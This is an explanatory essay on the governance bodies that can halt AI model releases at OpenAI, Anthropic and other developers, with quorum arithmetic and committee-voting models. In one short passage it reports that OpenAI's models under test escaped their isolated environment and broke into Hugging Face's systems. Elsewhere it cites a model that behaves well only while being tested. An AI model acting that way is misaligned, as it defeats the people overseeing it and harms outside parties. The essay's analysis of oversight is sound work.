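# Can a small safety committee stop a dangerous AI release?

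## What does a committee need in order to stop an AI release?

Executives at AI companies usually decide whether to release a large model, the kind of system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. At some companies, a small group outside management also has a say. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a handful of directors, can halt a release. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's directors. Here, an "oversight body" is any board, committee or trust that supervises a company's management and is not part of it. "Halting power" is the formal right to delay or forbid a release, or to demand safeguards first.

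Such bodies exist because a release can endanger people who don't profit from it. If a model helped someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims would never have dealt with the company that made it. Economists call such harms externalities. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the larger the externalities, the less ordinary corporate governance can be expected to serve outsiders, since only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside stockholders' interests. In Anthropic's view, this legal form lets directors consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

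### Who answers to whom

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. Under Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, a corporation's board directs its business. Usually, stockholders elect the board, the board picks and oversees the chief executive, and the chief executive hires everyone else.

A board committee is made up of some of those directors and answers to the board that created it. Delaware law lets a board form a committee of as few as one director and give it most of the board's powers. OpenAI's SSC belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the commercial company, so its members answer to the Foundation's board rather than the board of the company they check.

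A trust that appoints directors is one step further removed from the release decision. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that Anthropic's trustees hold a special class of shares that carries the right to elect directors. They can now appoint and remove four of the seven directors, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose new trustees in consultation with it. The trustees can also advise the board, but the board runs the company, and Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

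A management-level safety committee consists of employees who report to the executives whose plans they review. It will often know more than a board committee but have less power to act. OpenAI (2025), in an update on its voluntary commitments, said that its Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and makes recommendations to leadership. The chief executive or a person he designates then decides. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write in *How to design an AI ethics board* that employees can get information more easily and know how the company really works. But senior management can disband their group at will, and they have less protection if they push for something unwelcome.

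### Terms

- A quorum is the number of members who must take part before a body's decision is valid. If a committee of five needs three, two members can talk but cannot decide.
- A vacancy is a seat that nobody holds, such as the fifth place on a five-seat trust with four trustees.
- A conflict of interest is a financial, professional or personal tie that could sway a member's judgment on the matter at hand. A director who votes on a model that her own firm is waiting to buy has one.
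- Recusal is a member's withdrawal from a decision because of a conflict of interest. The same director leaves the room and does not vote.
- An independent director is a board member who is not an executive and whom the board judges free of ties that would compromise judgment. A professor with no shares in the company and no contract with it would normally qualify.
- Information asymmetry is the gap between what management knows about a model and what the oversight body knows. Engineers see a failed test on Monday, and the committee reads a one-line summary of it two weeks later.
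- A default rule settles what happens if the body does not decide. "The model ships on Friday unless the committee objects" is one default rule, and "the model waits until the committee approves" is the opposite one.

Some of these requirements are less clear-cut than they look. Independence, for instance, depends partly on a board's judgment of its own members. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, which set conditions for the company's restructuring, bars employees and managers from counting as independent, but has the commercial company's board decide whether a director has any other compromising relationship.

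The Delaware Code usually sets a full board's quorum at a majority of all seats, filled or not, and a committee's at a majority of the members then serving. A five-seat board with two vacancies therefore needs all three remaining directors to attend, while a five-seat committee with two vacancies needs only two of its three members. This lets a committee keep working after more vacancies than a board could, though its decisions may then rest on two people.

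### Six steps

For an oversight body to stop a dangerous release, all of the following have to happen:

1. The body learns of the danger.
2. It is able to meet in time.
3. Enough of its members are entitled to vote.
4. They judge the danger correctly.
5. They vote to stop the release.
6. The company obeys.

Judging and voting are separate steps because a member can believe a model is dangerous and still let it through, perhaps to avoid a fight with the chief executive or for fear that a less careful rival will get ahead.

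If each of the six steps has an independent 90% chance of going right, the chance that all six do is 0.9^6, or about 53%, so the committee would miss nearly half of the dangerous releases. At 95% per step, the overall chance is 74%. To reach 90% overall, each step would have to work more than 98% of the time. People commonly overestimate the chance that a series of likely events will all happen, so a committee whose steps each look reliable can inspire more confidence than it deserves. The overall chance also can't be higher than that of the weakest step. If the committee hears about a danger only half the time, it can't stop more than half of the dangerous releases, however good its judgment is.

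Political scientists have argued over this kind of calculation since Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky applied it to government programmes in their book *Implementation*. Programmes needed so many approvals that the success of any of them seemed paradoxical. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, found much more reason for optimism when the model allowed for linked steps and persistence. A committee can also persist, for example by asking again for a test report it did not get. If every step allowed a second, equally good attempt, each step's chance of success would rise from 90% to 99%, and the whole chain would succeed 94% of the time. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, objected that the model's result depends on its assumptions and that its probabilities had no empirical basis. That criticism applies here too, because the 90% is an illustration and not a measurement.

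Real steps are not independent, so with six steps at 90% each, the chance that all of them succeed can lie anywhere between 40% and 90%. It is 90% if the failures always happen together and 40% if no two ever do, because the six 10% risks then add up to 60%. Failures at an AI company probably do cluster. An executive set on shipping a model might hold back a test result, leave the committee two days to read the file, and then look for a way around its vote. Clustering raises the average success rate, but it concentrates the failures in the cases for which the company created the committee.

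The chance of stopping a release also depends on the default rule. The calculation above assumes that the release goes ahead unless the committee stops it. The California memorandum promises the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, which suggests that a release should wait for the committee. If so, a committee that cannot meet or lacks a quorum blocks the release by doing nothing. Using the same 90% figures, and still treating the steps as independent, the committee is unable to act 19% of the time. In the other 81%, it must learn of the danger, judge correctly and vote to stop, which it manages 73% of the time. The release is therefore blocked 78% of the time. Allowing for a 90% chance that the block is obeyed, the chance of stopping the release is about 70%, compared with 53% under the other default. The drawback is that a committee that cannot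 act also holds up safe models.

None of these figures measures the chance that a dangerous model reaches the public, because engineers or executives may stop the release long before a committee hears of it.

### Fragility

A committee is fragile if losing one or two people, or one source of information, disables it. For example, a committee of four with a quorum of three cannot decide after one resignation and one recusal. A committee of twelve with a quorum of seven would have to lose six members before it was unable to decide.

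In *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. Farley* (Laster, 2020), two of the three directors of a defence-technology company had resigned within a year, leaving only George Farley. He asked at least six people to join the board, but all declined. He then issued himself 25 million shares and a salary of $150,000 a year. Delaware's Court of Chancery held that he could not validly do either, because one director was not a quorum on a three-seat board and could not avoid that rule by signing a written consent alone. It also held that a court could still validate such acts afterwards. The case did not involve AI, but a sole remaining director who wanted to order a safety halt under the same rules would face the same problem.

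Adding seats protects a committee against departures only if members leave for unrelated reasons. Schuett and colleagues recount that nine of the eleven members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned after the company, which makes Taser weapons, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting the board. Extra seats help even less with missing information. If a committee learns everything from one executive, twelve members will miss whatever the briefing leaves out, just as four would.

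### Formal power and the ability to act

The SSC has strong formal power. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. Its chair may attend the commercial board's meetings and receives the safety information that goes to that board. Formal power differs from the ability to act, which depends on whether the committee's members can complete all six steps in practice. For example, the right to information covers only what the commercial board receives, so it excludes a test result that management never sends to that board.

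Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, pointed out that the SSC's members are all part-time and that there is no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. OpenAI may have such staff without disclosing it. Still, part-time directors depend heavily on what management gives them, and the right to halt releases does not give them staff to read the test logs. In *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, said OpenAI's commitments could be "a really big deal" if board members took them seriously, but could also turn out to be only words on paper.

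The best-known example of the gap between formal and real power involved the dismissal of a chief executive, not a release. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, as it was clearly entitled to do, but he was back four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from this that the real distribution of power in an AI company may not match the documents. It also noted that such a trust has a hard task because its whole purpose is to act against people with enormous incentives to resist.

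An advisory body with no binding vote can still publish its objections, and its members can threaten to resign. Schuett and colleagues count both as ways to make a company listen.

### The case for a small body

There is still a serious case for keeping the committee small, and parts of it are old. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" are much more typical of one person's work than of a group's, and that these qualities diminish as the group grows.

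The most obvious benefit of a small committee is speed, which matters because a company may want to release a model within days of its final tests. Delaware law allows a committee to meet by telephone, or to act without meeting if every member consents in writing, and four signatures are much easier to collect than twenty.

Confidentiality matters because a committee that does its job will read about the weaknesses of an unreleased model, including ways to misuse it. Each extra reader could leak that information, and managers may be franker with four people than with twenty. But confidentiality also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a committee ever uses its power to stop a release. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the SSC, declined in 2025 to tell O'Brien whether the panel had ever done so, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings.

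Four named directors are also easier to hold responsible than a council of twenty. Hamilton thought that spreading a decision over several people "tends to conceal faults", because each can blame the others and the public never learns who was at fault.

Small boards may also find it easier to discuss issues and reach agreement, according to Schuett and colleagues. This matters because a body that cannot agree tends towards inaction. They add that a conflict of interest can have an outsized effect on a small board. On a committee of four, one compromised member holds a quarter of the votes. Anthropic similarly argued that a young company often works best with streamlined governance, but it expected checks and balances to become more important as the company matured and its effects on society grew.

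Hamilton's arguments give small committees only limited support, however. He wanted a single executive, and he thought a small council more dangerous than one person because "an artful leader" could easily unite its members behind a common scheme. He also praised speed only in people who carry out policy. In a legislature, he wrote, haste is more often an evil than a benefit, and disagreement helps to check the excesses of the majority. A committee that reviews an executive's plan seems closer to a legislature in this respect. How much it needs speed then depends largely on the default rule. A slow committee delays the company if the release must wait for its approval, but fails to protect the public if the release goes ahead without it.

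## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies today?

OpenAI and Anthropic have each set up a check on releases outside management. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can act on a release directly. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other executive decide on releases together, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can in most cases affect a release only through the directors it elects, who oversee the chief executive.

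### How OpenAI's committee got its veto

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024 as an advisory panel. Its first task was to review the company's safeguards over 90 days and make recommendations, and the full board would decide what to do with them (OpenAI, 2024). The committee had four directors and five employees. The directors were Bret Taylor, the chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. The employees included the chief scientist and the heads of security and safety systems. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company, and Altman was reviewing safeguards for which he was responsible. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board in June and became the committee's tenth member.

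In September 2024, OpenAI turned the panel into an oversight committee. Altman, Taylor and the employees left, and Zico Kolter became chair, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. OpenAI announced that the committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

The full extent of the SSC's powers has been hard to establish ever since. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) traced them to a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. This matters because the later agreements with the attorneys general require the SSC's powers to be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization" but don't describe that practice in full.

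### The 2025 agreements

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could influence OpenAI's restructuring because a charity controlled the company. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, and OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After reviews lasting about a year, both attorneys general accepted a different plan in October 2025, under which the nonprofit kept control of a new public benefit corporation. The conditions they set largely match. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists four that bear directly on releases:

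- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit and does not move to the commercial company.
- Its oversight covers the development of models as well as their deployment, and it can require safeguards or a halt even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit release.
- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the commercial board.
- On safety and security issues, the commercial company's directors may consider only the mission. They must leave stockholders' financial interests out of account.

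A risk threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a company's rules call for stronger safeguards. The second condition lets the committee act on a danger that the thresholds do not cover. Without it, management, which writes those rules, could object to a halt on the grounds that the model had stayed below the threshold.

The fourth condition makes it harder for the commercial board to resist a halt. Not For Private Gain noted that the attorneys general count every action and decision of the SSC's members as a safety and security issue. A commercial director who opposed a halt because of lost revenue would therefore be relying on a reason that the company's charter excludes. Anthropic's directors have a looser standard because they must still weigh stockholders' interests in such decisions.

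It is less clear how far "safety and security" extends. California's memorandum mentions a contract that gives the SSC its approval right, but OpenAI has not published the contract's wording. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked, for example, whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

Dangers can also arise before a release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A power to stop only releases would not have helped. The SSC also has authority over development, which suggests it could have demanded changes to the tests, but OpenAI has not said whether the committee took part in the decisions that led to the incident.

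### Who controls the committee

When the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the SSC, it named Kolter as the committee's chair but did not list the other members. If D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve, the committee now has five members. Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act in line with human interests. He led similar research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees. Kolter is also an AI researcher, so at least two members can judge technical evidence for themselves.

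The Foundation's board has nearly the same members as the commercial company's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not sit on both. Taylor chairs both boards. Altman sits on both, so although he has left the committee, he still belongs to the board it answers to.

A board can ordinarily replace a committee's members or narrow its powers. The Foundation's directors have less freedom because the agreements require the SSC to keep its authority, and OpenAI must give the Delaware attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. But the agreements do not guarantee any member a seat, and nothing in Delaware's published list of commitments would stop the board from choosing a more compliant chair, as long as that person stayed off the commercial board.

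The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap between the boards by requiring that, within a year, a second director in addition to the SSC's chair serve only on the Foundation's board. In July 2026 OpenAI instead gave two new directors seats on both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. Christiano's appointment appears to meet the requirement, since he will attend the commercial board's meetings only as a non-voting observer.

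The Foundation can also act above the committee, because it alone appoints the commercial company's directors and it can remove them. Stockholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation held 26% of the common equity at the restructuring. If it still holds that share and votes follow equity, the other stockholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director it wanted to keep. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so in a dispute they would have to discipline a board they belong to. Not For Private Gain argued that if these directors were loyal mainly to the commercial company, the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless".

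The Foundation also has money at stake. Its equity was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and it holds a warrant for more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The campaign worried that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Individual members do not receive that money, so they are probably under less pressure than someone who owned the shares.

If the SSC allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the attorneys general could in principle intervene, because they enforce the duties of nonprofit directors. They are entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and can hire experts at OpenAI's expense to assess certain major transactions. Anthropic's trust has no such public supervisor. The agreements with the attorneys general may not be permanent, however. Fortune (2026) quoted a warning that OpenAI might ask to modify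 them if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### The Safety Advisory Group

Most of the detailed work happens below OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal rulebook for severe risks, the Safety Advisory Group mainly identifies how a model could cause severe harm, determines whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group can recommend against a release but cannot forbid it.

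The group's place in OpenAI's rules has become less certain. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower rulebook, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's AI safety law SB 53 and a European code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework does not assign those tasks to the group, and it applies largely to models that OpenAI releases outside the company. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new framework. The older one remained in effect, so the group kept its role, but that role has less legal support.

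The Preparedness Framework was also out of date. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not revised it since April 2025, before the restructuring, and it did not mention the SSC's power under the agreements to require safeguards or stop a deployment. In August 2026, OpenAI promised an update. Until the framework matches the agreements, an outsider cannot tell from it how a warning from the advisory group should lead to an SSC vote.

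### Who approves a release at Anthropic

At Anthropic, management makes the first decision. Sharma (2026) explains the process in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*. Before each release, an internal team tests the model for abilities that could help cyberattackers. Based on the results, Anthropic may delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets its rules for managing risks from more capable models. Under this policy, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the risk assessment and the resulting plan are adequate.

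The one important exception is when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds relatively little danger because other companies' models already pose the same risks. Both the board and the trust must then explicitly approve the Risk Report, in which Anthropic sets out its assessment. This brings the trust close to having a veto, since the company lacks approval if either body refuses or fails to act. But managers presumably decide first, when they prepare the report, whether the case "relies heavily" on the comparison with rivals. Sharma asked who ensures that the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds.

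Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026, named its two members: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The committee is the closest counterpart to OpenAI's SSC, but Sharma describes it only as helping to oversee model safety and security. If it cannot halt a release itself, its members would have to persuade the rest of the board to do so. Under Delaware's usual quorum rule, both members would have to take part in any committee decision.

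### What the trust can do

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, sets out the limits of the trust's special stock, called Class T. The stock pays nothing and carries no stockholder vote except on electing and removing the trust's directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out from the same filing that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy.

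Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, nevertheless described the trust as able to stop company decisions. Apart from the Risk Report exception, it can do so only indirectly. If the trustees learned that Amodei was about to release a model they considered dangerous, they could advise the board to stop him. If the board refused, they could replace directors they had elected, and a new majority could then order a halt or dismiss the chief executive. That could easily take longer than the days between a model's final tests and its release. The threat of removal might work faster, since directors who depend on the trustees for their seats have a reason to listen to them.

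The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic's board picked the original five in 2023 for one-year terms and gave them the right to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. Of those five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust, is still a trustee. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed three others in October, when the fifth seat was empty: Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". None of the four is mainly an AI researcher, so they may need more help than Kolter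 or Christiano in judging a disputed test result. They need less of that expertise for their usual task of choosing directors.

### The seventh vote

The trust's four seats are just enough for a majority on Anthropic's seven-seat board. Shortly before the share sale, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, identified Narasimhan, Liddell and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as three of the trust's directors. The fourth seat was vacant. The other three directors were Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president and board chair, and the investor Yasmin Razavi. If those three sided with management over a release, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against it to stop it. With one seat empty, they could only tie the vote, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties.

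The trust is also not completely free to choose the fourth director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, reports that one of the four seats is "designated". When the trust nominates someone for that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a vote of employees. Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally requires nominating committees to be independent, which would exclude her, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust's control of the board makes it a "controlled company".

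This check is narrower than a veto by management. The committee cannot install its own candidate by refusing the trust's, and employees may well side with the trustees, particularly in a dispute about safety. But the trust needs the fourth seat for a majority, so its control of the board could come to depend on an employee vote.

### The founders' votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single Class F share. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but it gives the co-founders no vote on the four directors the trust chooses. Issuing more stock does not dilute the share's voting power. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026, as Stokel-Walker reported, and all holders of the ordinary Class A shares split the remaining 49.9% of the votes.

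The founders control the share's votes only if most of them agree on how to cast them. Otherwise, the votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. After that, according to KSL, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the seats up for election each year.

Stockholders do not vote on individual models, so the founders' share affects a release decision mostly through those three board seats. It protects Amodei both from investors who want a faster release and from those who want a slower one. Whether it makes a halt more or less likely therefore depends on the founders' own judgment.

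### Can stockholders overrule the trust?

The supermajority override has been part of the trust's design from the beginning. In 2023 Anthropic called it a "failsafe" and said, without giving percentages, that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. The company's reason was that the trust was an experiment and that such designs are rarely right on the first try.

That omission started a long dispute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown the trustees could do anything that stockholders disliked. In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust's outside lawyers presented the arrangement more favourably, as a way to fine-tune corporate governance for a company whose technology might become immensely powerful.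 Both could be right, because the trustees may have influence in ordinary times but lose it in a conflict with nearly all of the investors. A paper that Fortune reported on in June 2026 judged Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

In early October, loops found no provision in Anthropic's charter for overriding the trust. Converting the trust's special stock into common stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of shares. He concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement, which was secret at the time. Anthropic filed the agreement with its S-1 later that month, so the complaint about secrecy is now much weaker.

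The founders' new share also changes the dispute. If it counts towards a supermajority, the other stockholders can't overrule the trust against the founders' wishes, because they have only 49.9% of the votes between them. The founders couldn't overrule it alone either, but Mowshowitz read the S-1 as allowing them to do so together with the employees. In that case, the trust's main vulnerability may have moved from investors in general to the founders and employees. If the share doesn't count, outside investors have much more say.

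If someone broke the trust's rules, the trustees, the company, or the holder of the founders' share could enforce the agreement. According to Sharma, outside stockholders can do so only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant voting power for a year and keep it throughout the lawsuit. Reuters reported an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, so very few investors could meet that condition, even as a group. No public official has a role like the one the attorneys general have at OpenAI.

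### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large developers rely mainly on management. In their 2025 safety frameworks, Google DeepMind assigned reviews to internal councils, Microsoft left the final decision to the executives in charge of its AI governance or their delegates, and Meta referred to senior decision-makers. xAI planned to name "risk owners" responsible for particular dangers. None of these frameworks described a trust or a committee of outside directors with its own power to halt a release.

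The parent companies' boards could still order a halt. At Meta, however, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and could replace directors who halted a release against his wishes.

### The designs compared

| Body | Members | Who appoints and removes them | What it can order | Unpublished or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Kolter (chair), Christiano and other Foundation directors | The Foundation's board | Safeguards or a halt, even where risk thresholds permit release | The 2024 document on its powers, the approval contract and the full current membership |
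| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Employees | Management | Nothing; it advises the chief executive or his delegate | How its work fits the SSC's powers under the 2025 agreements |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Shah (chair), Bernanke, Fontaine and Stubbs, with one vacancy in October 2026 | The trustees | Election and removal of four of seven directors, with a check on one seat; approval of some Risk Reports | Who settles a dispute with the board or management |
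| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Narasimhan and Liddell | Anthropic's board | No reported power to halt a release | Whether it can act without the full board |
| Anthropic's release decision-makers | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board appoints the chief executive | Release, delay, restriction or withholding of a model | Who ensures that they seek the trust's approval when the policy requires it |
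| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, under their 2025 frameworks | Executives, internal councils or other employees | Management | Varies; executives or internal reviewers make release decisions | What part, if any, outside directors play in a release |

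## Does a small committee decide worse than a large one?

OpenAI's safety committee appears to have five members, and Anthropic's trust and its board's safety committee are no larger. Whether a larger group would judge a model better depends mainly on what each extra member knows that the others don't.

### The jury theorem

The classic argument for larger groups comes from the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet, who worked out in 1785 how often a majority vote gives the right answer. According to *Jury Theorems* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his result assumes that the group chooses between two options, one of which is correct, and that each voter has the same chance of being right, above 50% and independent of the other voters. If these conditions hold, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 100%.

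Suppose each member of a committee independently has a 70% chance of being right about a model. In a committee of three, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78% of the time. The same calculation gives 84% for five members and 90% for nine.

The effect reverses when each member is right less than half the time. If each member is right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. Someone who usually judges well can be this unreliable on a particular kind of case. The encyclopedia's example is a trial in which witnesses seem honest but are lying. For an AI committee, an example might be a model that behaves well only while it is being tested.

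The theorem also applies only if the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen has such an answer. How much risk to accept in return for the model's benefits is partly a question of values, and philosophers disagree about whether such questions have correct answers. There may still be reasons other than Condorcet's to involve more people in that judgment, such as fairness to those who bear the risk.

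### When everyone reads the same briefing

It is hard to make committee members' errors independent. Even if members vote in secret and never talk to each other, they can all make the same mistake because they read the same report.

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) adapts Condorcet's result to a group whose members see only the same body of evidence, which may be misleading. Each member has a better than even chance of reading that evidence as an ideal observer would. Adding members corrects misreadings but can't correct for misleading evidence. As the group grows, its chance of being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence points to the right answer.

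For example, suppose a briefing supports the right decision 80% of the time and each member reads it correctly five times in six. A member alone is still right 70% of the time, including the few cases in which she misreads a misleading briefing and is right by accident. The table compares committees of such members with committees whose members err independently.

| Members | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, shared briefing |
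| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 9 | 90% | 79% |
| Very many | Approaches 100% | Approaches 80% |

Expanding the committee from three members to nine raises its chance of being right by 12 percentage points if members' errors are independent, but by four if they share a briefing. Five members with separate, equally good sources would be right 84% of the time, which no committee relying on the shared briefing could match at any size. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that a company could gain more by giving its existing members separate sources, such as an outside evaluator or a private talk with the testers, than by adding members.

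A larger committee can even do slightly worse. If management slanted its briefings so that they revealed the danger in only 40% of dangerous models, one member would recognise 43% of those models as dangerous and a committee of nine would recognise 40%. The nine would do worse because they would read the briefings more accurately, including the misleading ones.

Discussion helps most when members start with different information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as sharing sources, which does little for a group whose members already think alike and know the same things.

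### Adding weaker members

Condorcet also assumed that all members are equally good judges. Suppose a committee has three specialists who are each right 80% of the time, and that everyone errs independently. Their majority is right 90% of the time. Adding two people who are each right 60% of the time lowers that to 87%, while adding two who are each right 70% of the time raises it to 91%. New members who are better than a coin toss can still make the committee worse, because their votes count as much as the specialists' votes.

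This could matter for a safety committee, because few people can judge evidence about dangerous AI capabilities and have no ties to the company. But nobody knows the members' accuracy in advance. A company that admitted only machine-learning researchers might leave out a biologist who would have noticed that a test was badly designed. Less technical members can also defer to the specialists on technical points, which the calculation doesn't account for.

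### How many votes should a release need?

A committee can use a rule other than majority vote. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees that accept a project if at least a certain number of members approve it. In the model, members are more likely to approve a good project than a bad one, but they sometimes approve bad projects and reject good ones. Requiring more votes makes the committee accept fewer bad projects but also reject more good ones.

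In a release decision, a safe model counts as a good project and a dangerous model as a bad one. Suppose each committee member approves 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, and members make their errors independently.

| Votes needed to release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 5 | 16% | 1% |
| 4 of 5 | 3% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.2% | 41% |
| 3 of 7 | 35% | Under 0.1% |
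| 4 of 7 | 13% | 0.3% |

In this example, requiring four votes instead of three on a five-member committee prevents far more dangerous releases than adding two members and keeping majority rule. If the committee adds two members but still requires only three votes, the share of dangerous models released more than doubles, because the company can seek its three approvals from more people. Sah and Stiglitz found that the best number of required votes rises with committee size, but by less than the number of added members.

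The best voting rule also depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm they do. Sah and Stiglitz showed that a committee should require more votes when the projects before it are worse on the whole. If one model in 20 is dangerous, then on the figures above a simple majority is best if releasing a dangerous model does less than about 10 times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good. Between about 10 and 220 times, the committee should require four votes of five, and above that it should require unanimity. For a model that could help cause a pandemic, the ratio could easily be above 220.

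In the economists' model, rejection is final, but in practice a company can resubmit a blocked AI model after more tests. Wrongly blocking a safe model may therefore delay it by only a few weeks, which favours a stricter rule. But the company can also resubmit a dangerous model. If it submitted the same one three times and the committee judged it afresh each time, the chance of release under the four-vote rule would rise from 3% to 9%.

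A strict rule gives less protection when members share a misleading briefing, since all five may then approve. It might also make members less careful, because each knows that four colleagues must agree and could leave the checking to them. Sah and Stiglitz acknowledged that an organisation's design can affect individual errors, although their main analysis held those errors fixed. They showed that, whatever the rule, members with the same aims have no strategic reason to vote against their own assessment if each is more likely than not to be right about good projects and about bad ones.

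### What research on company boards has found

Advocates of small boards first relied on experience. Lipton and Lorsch wrote in *A Modest Proposal for Improved Corporate Governance* (1992) that the typical American board met fewer than eight times a year and that directors rarely spent as much as a working day together around each meeting. They argued that with more than ten members, it became harder for everyone to speak in the time available. The economist Michael Jensen also favoured small boards in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems* (1993). According to Kerin's *A numbers game*, Jensen wanted no more than seven or eight members, while Lorsch preferred eight or nine and would have allowed ten at most. Kerin calls these figures qualitative judgements. They are a reason to avoid a board of fifteen, but they don't support a board of four,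 because even the smallest figure is larger than OpenAI's committee.

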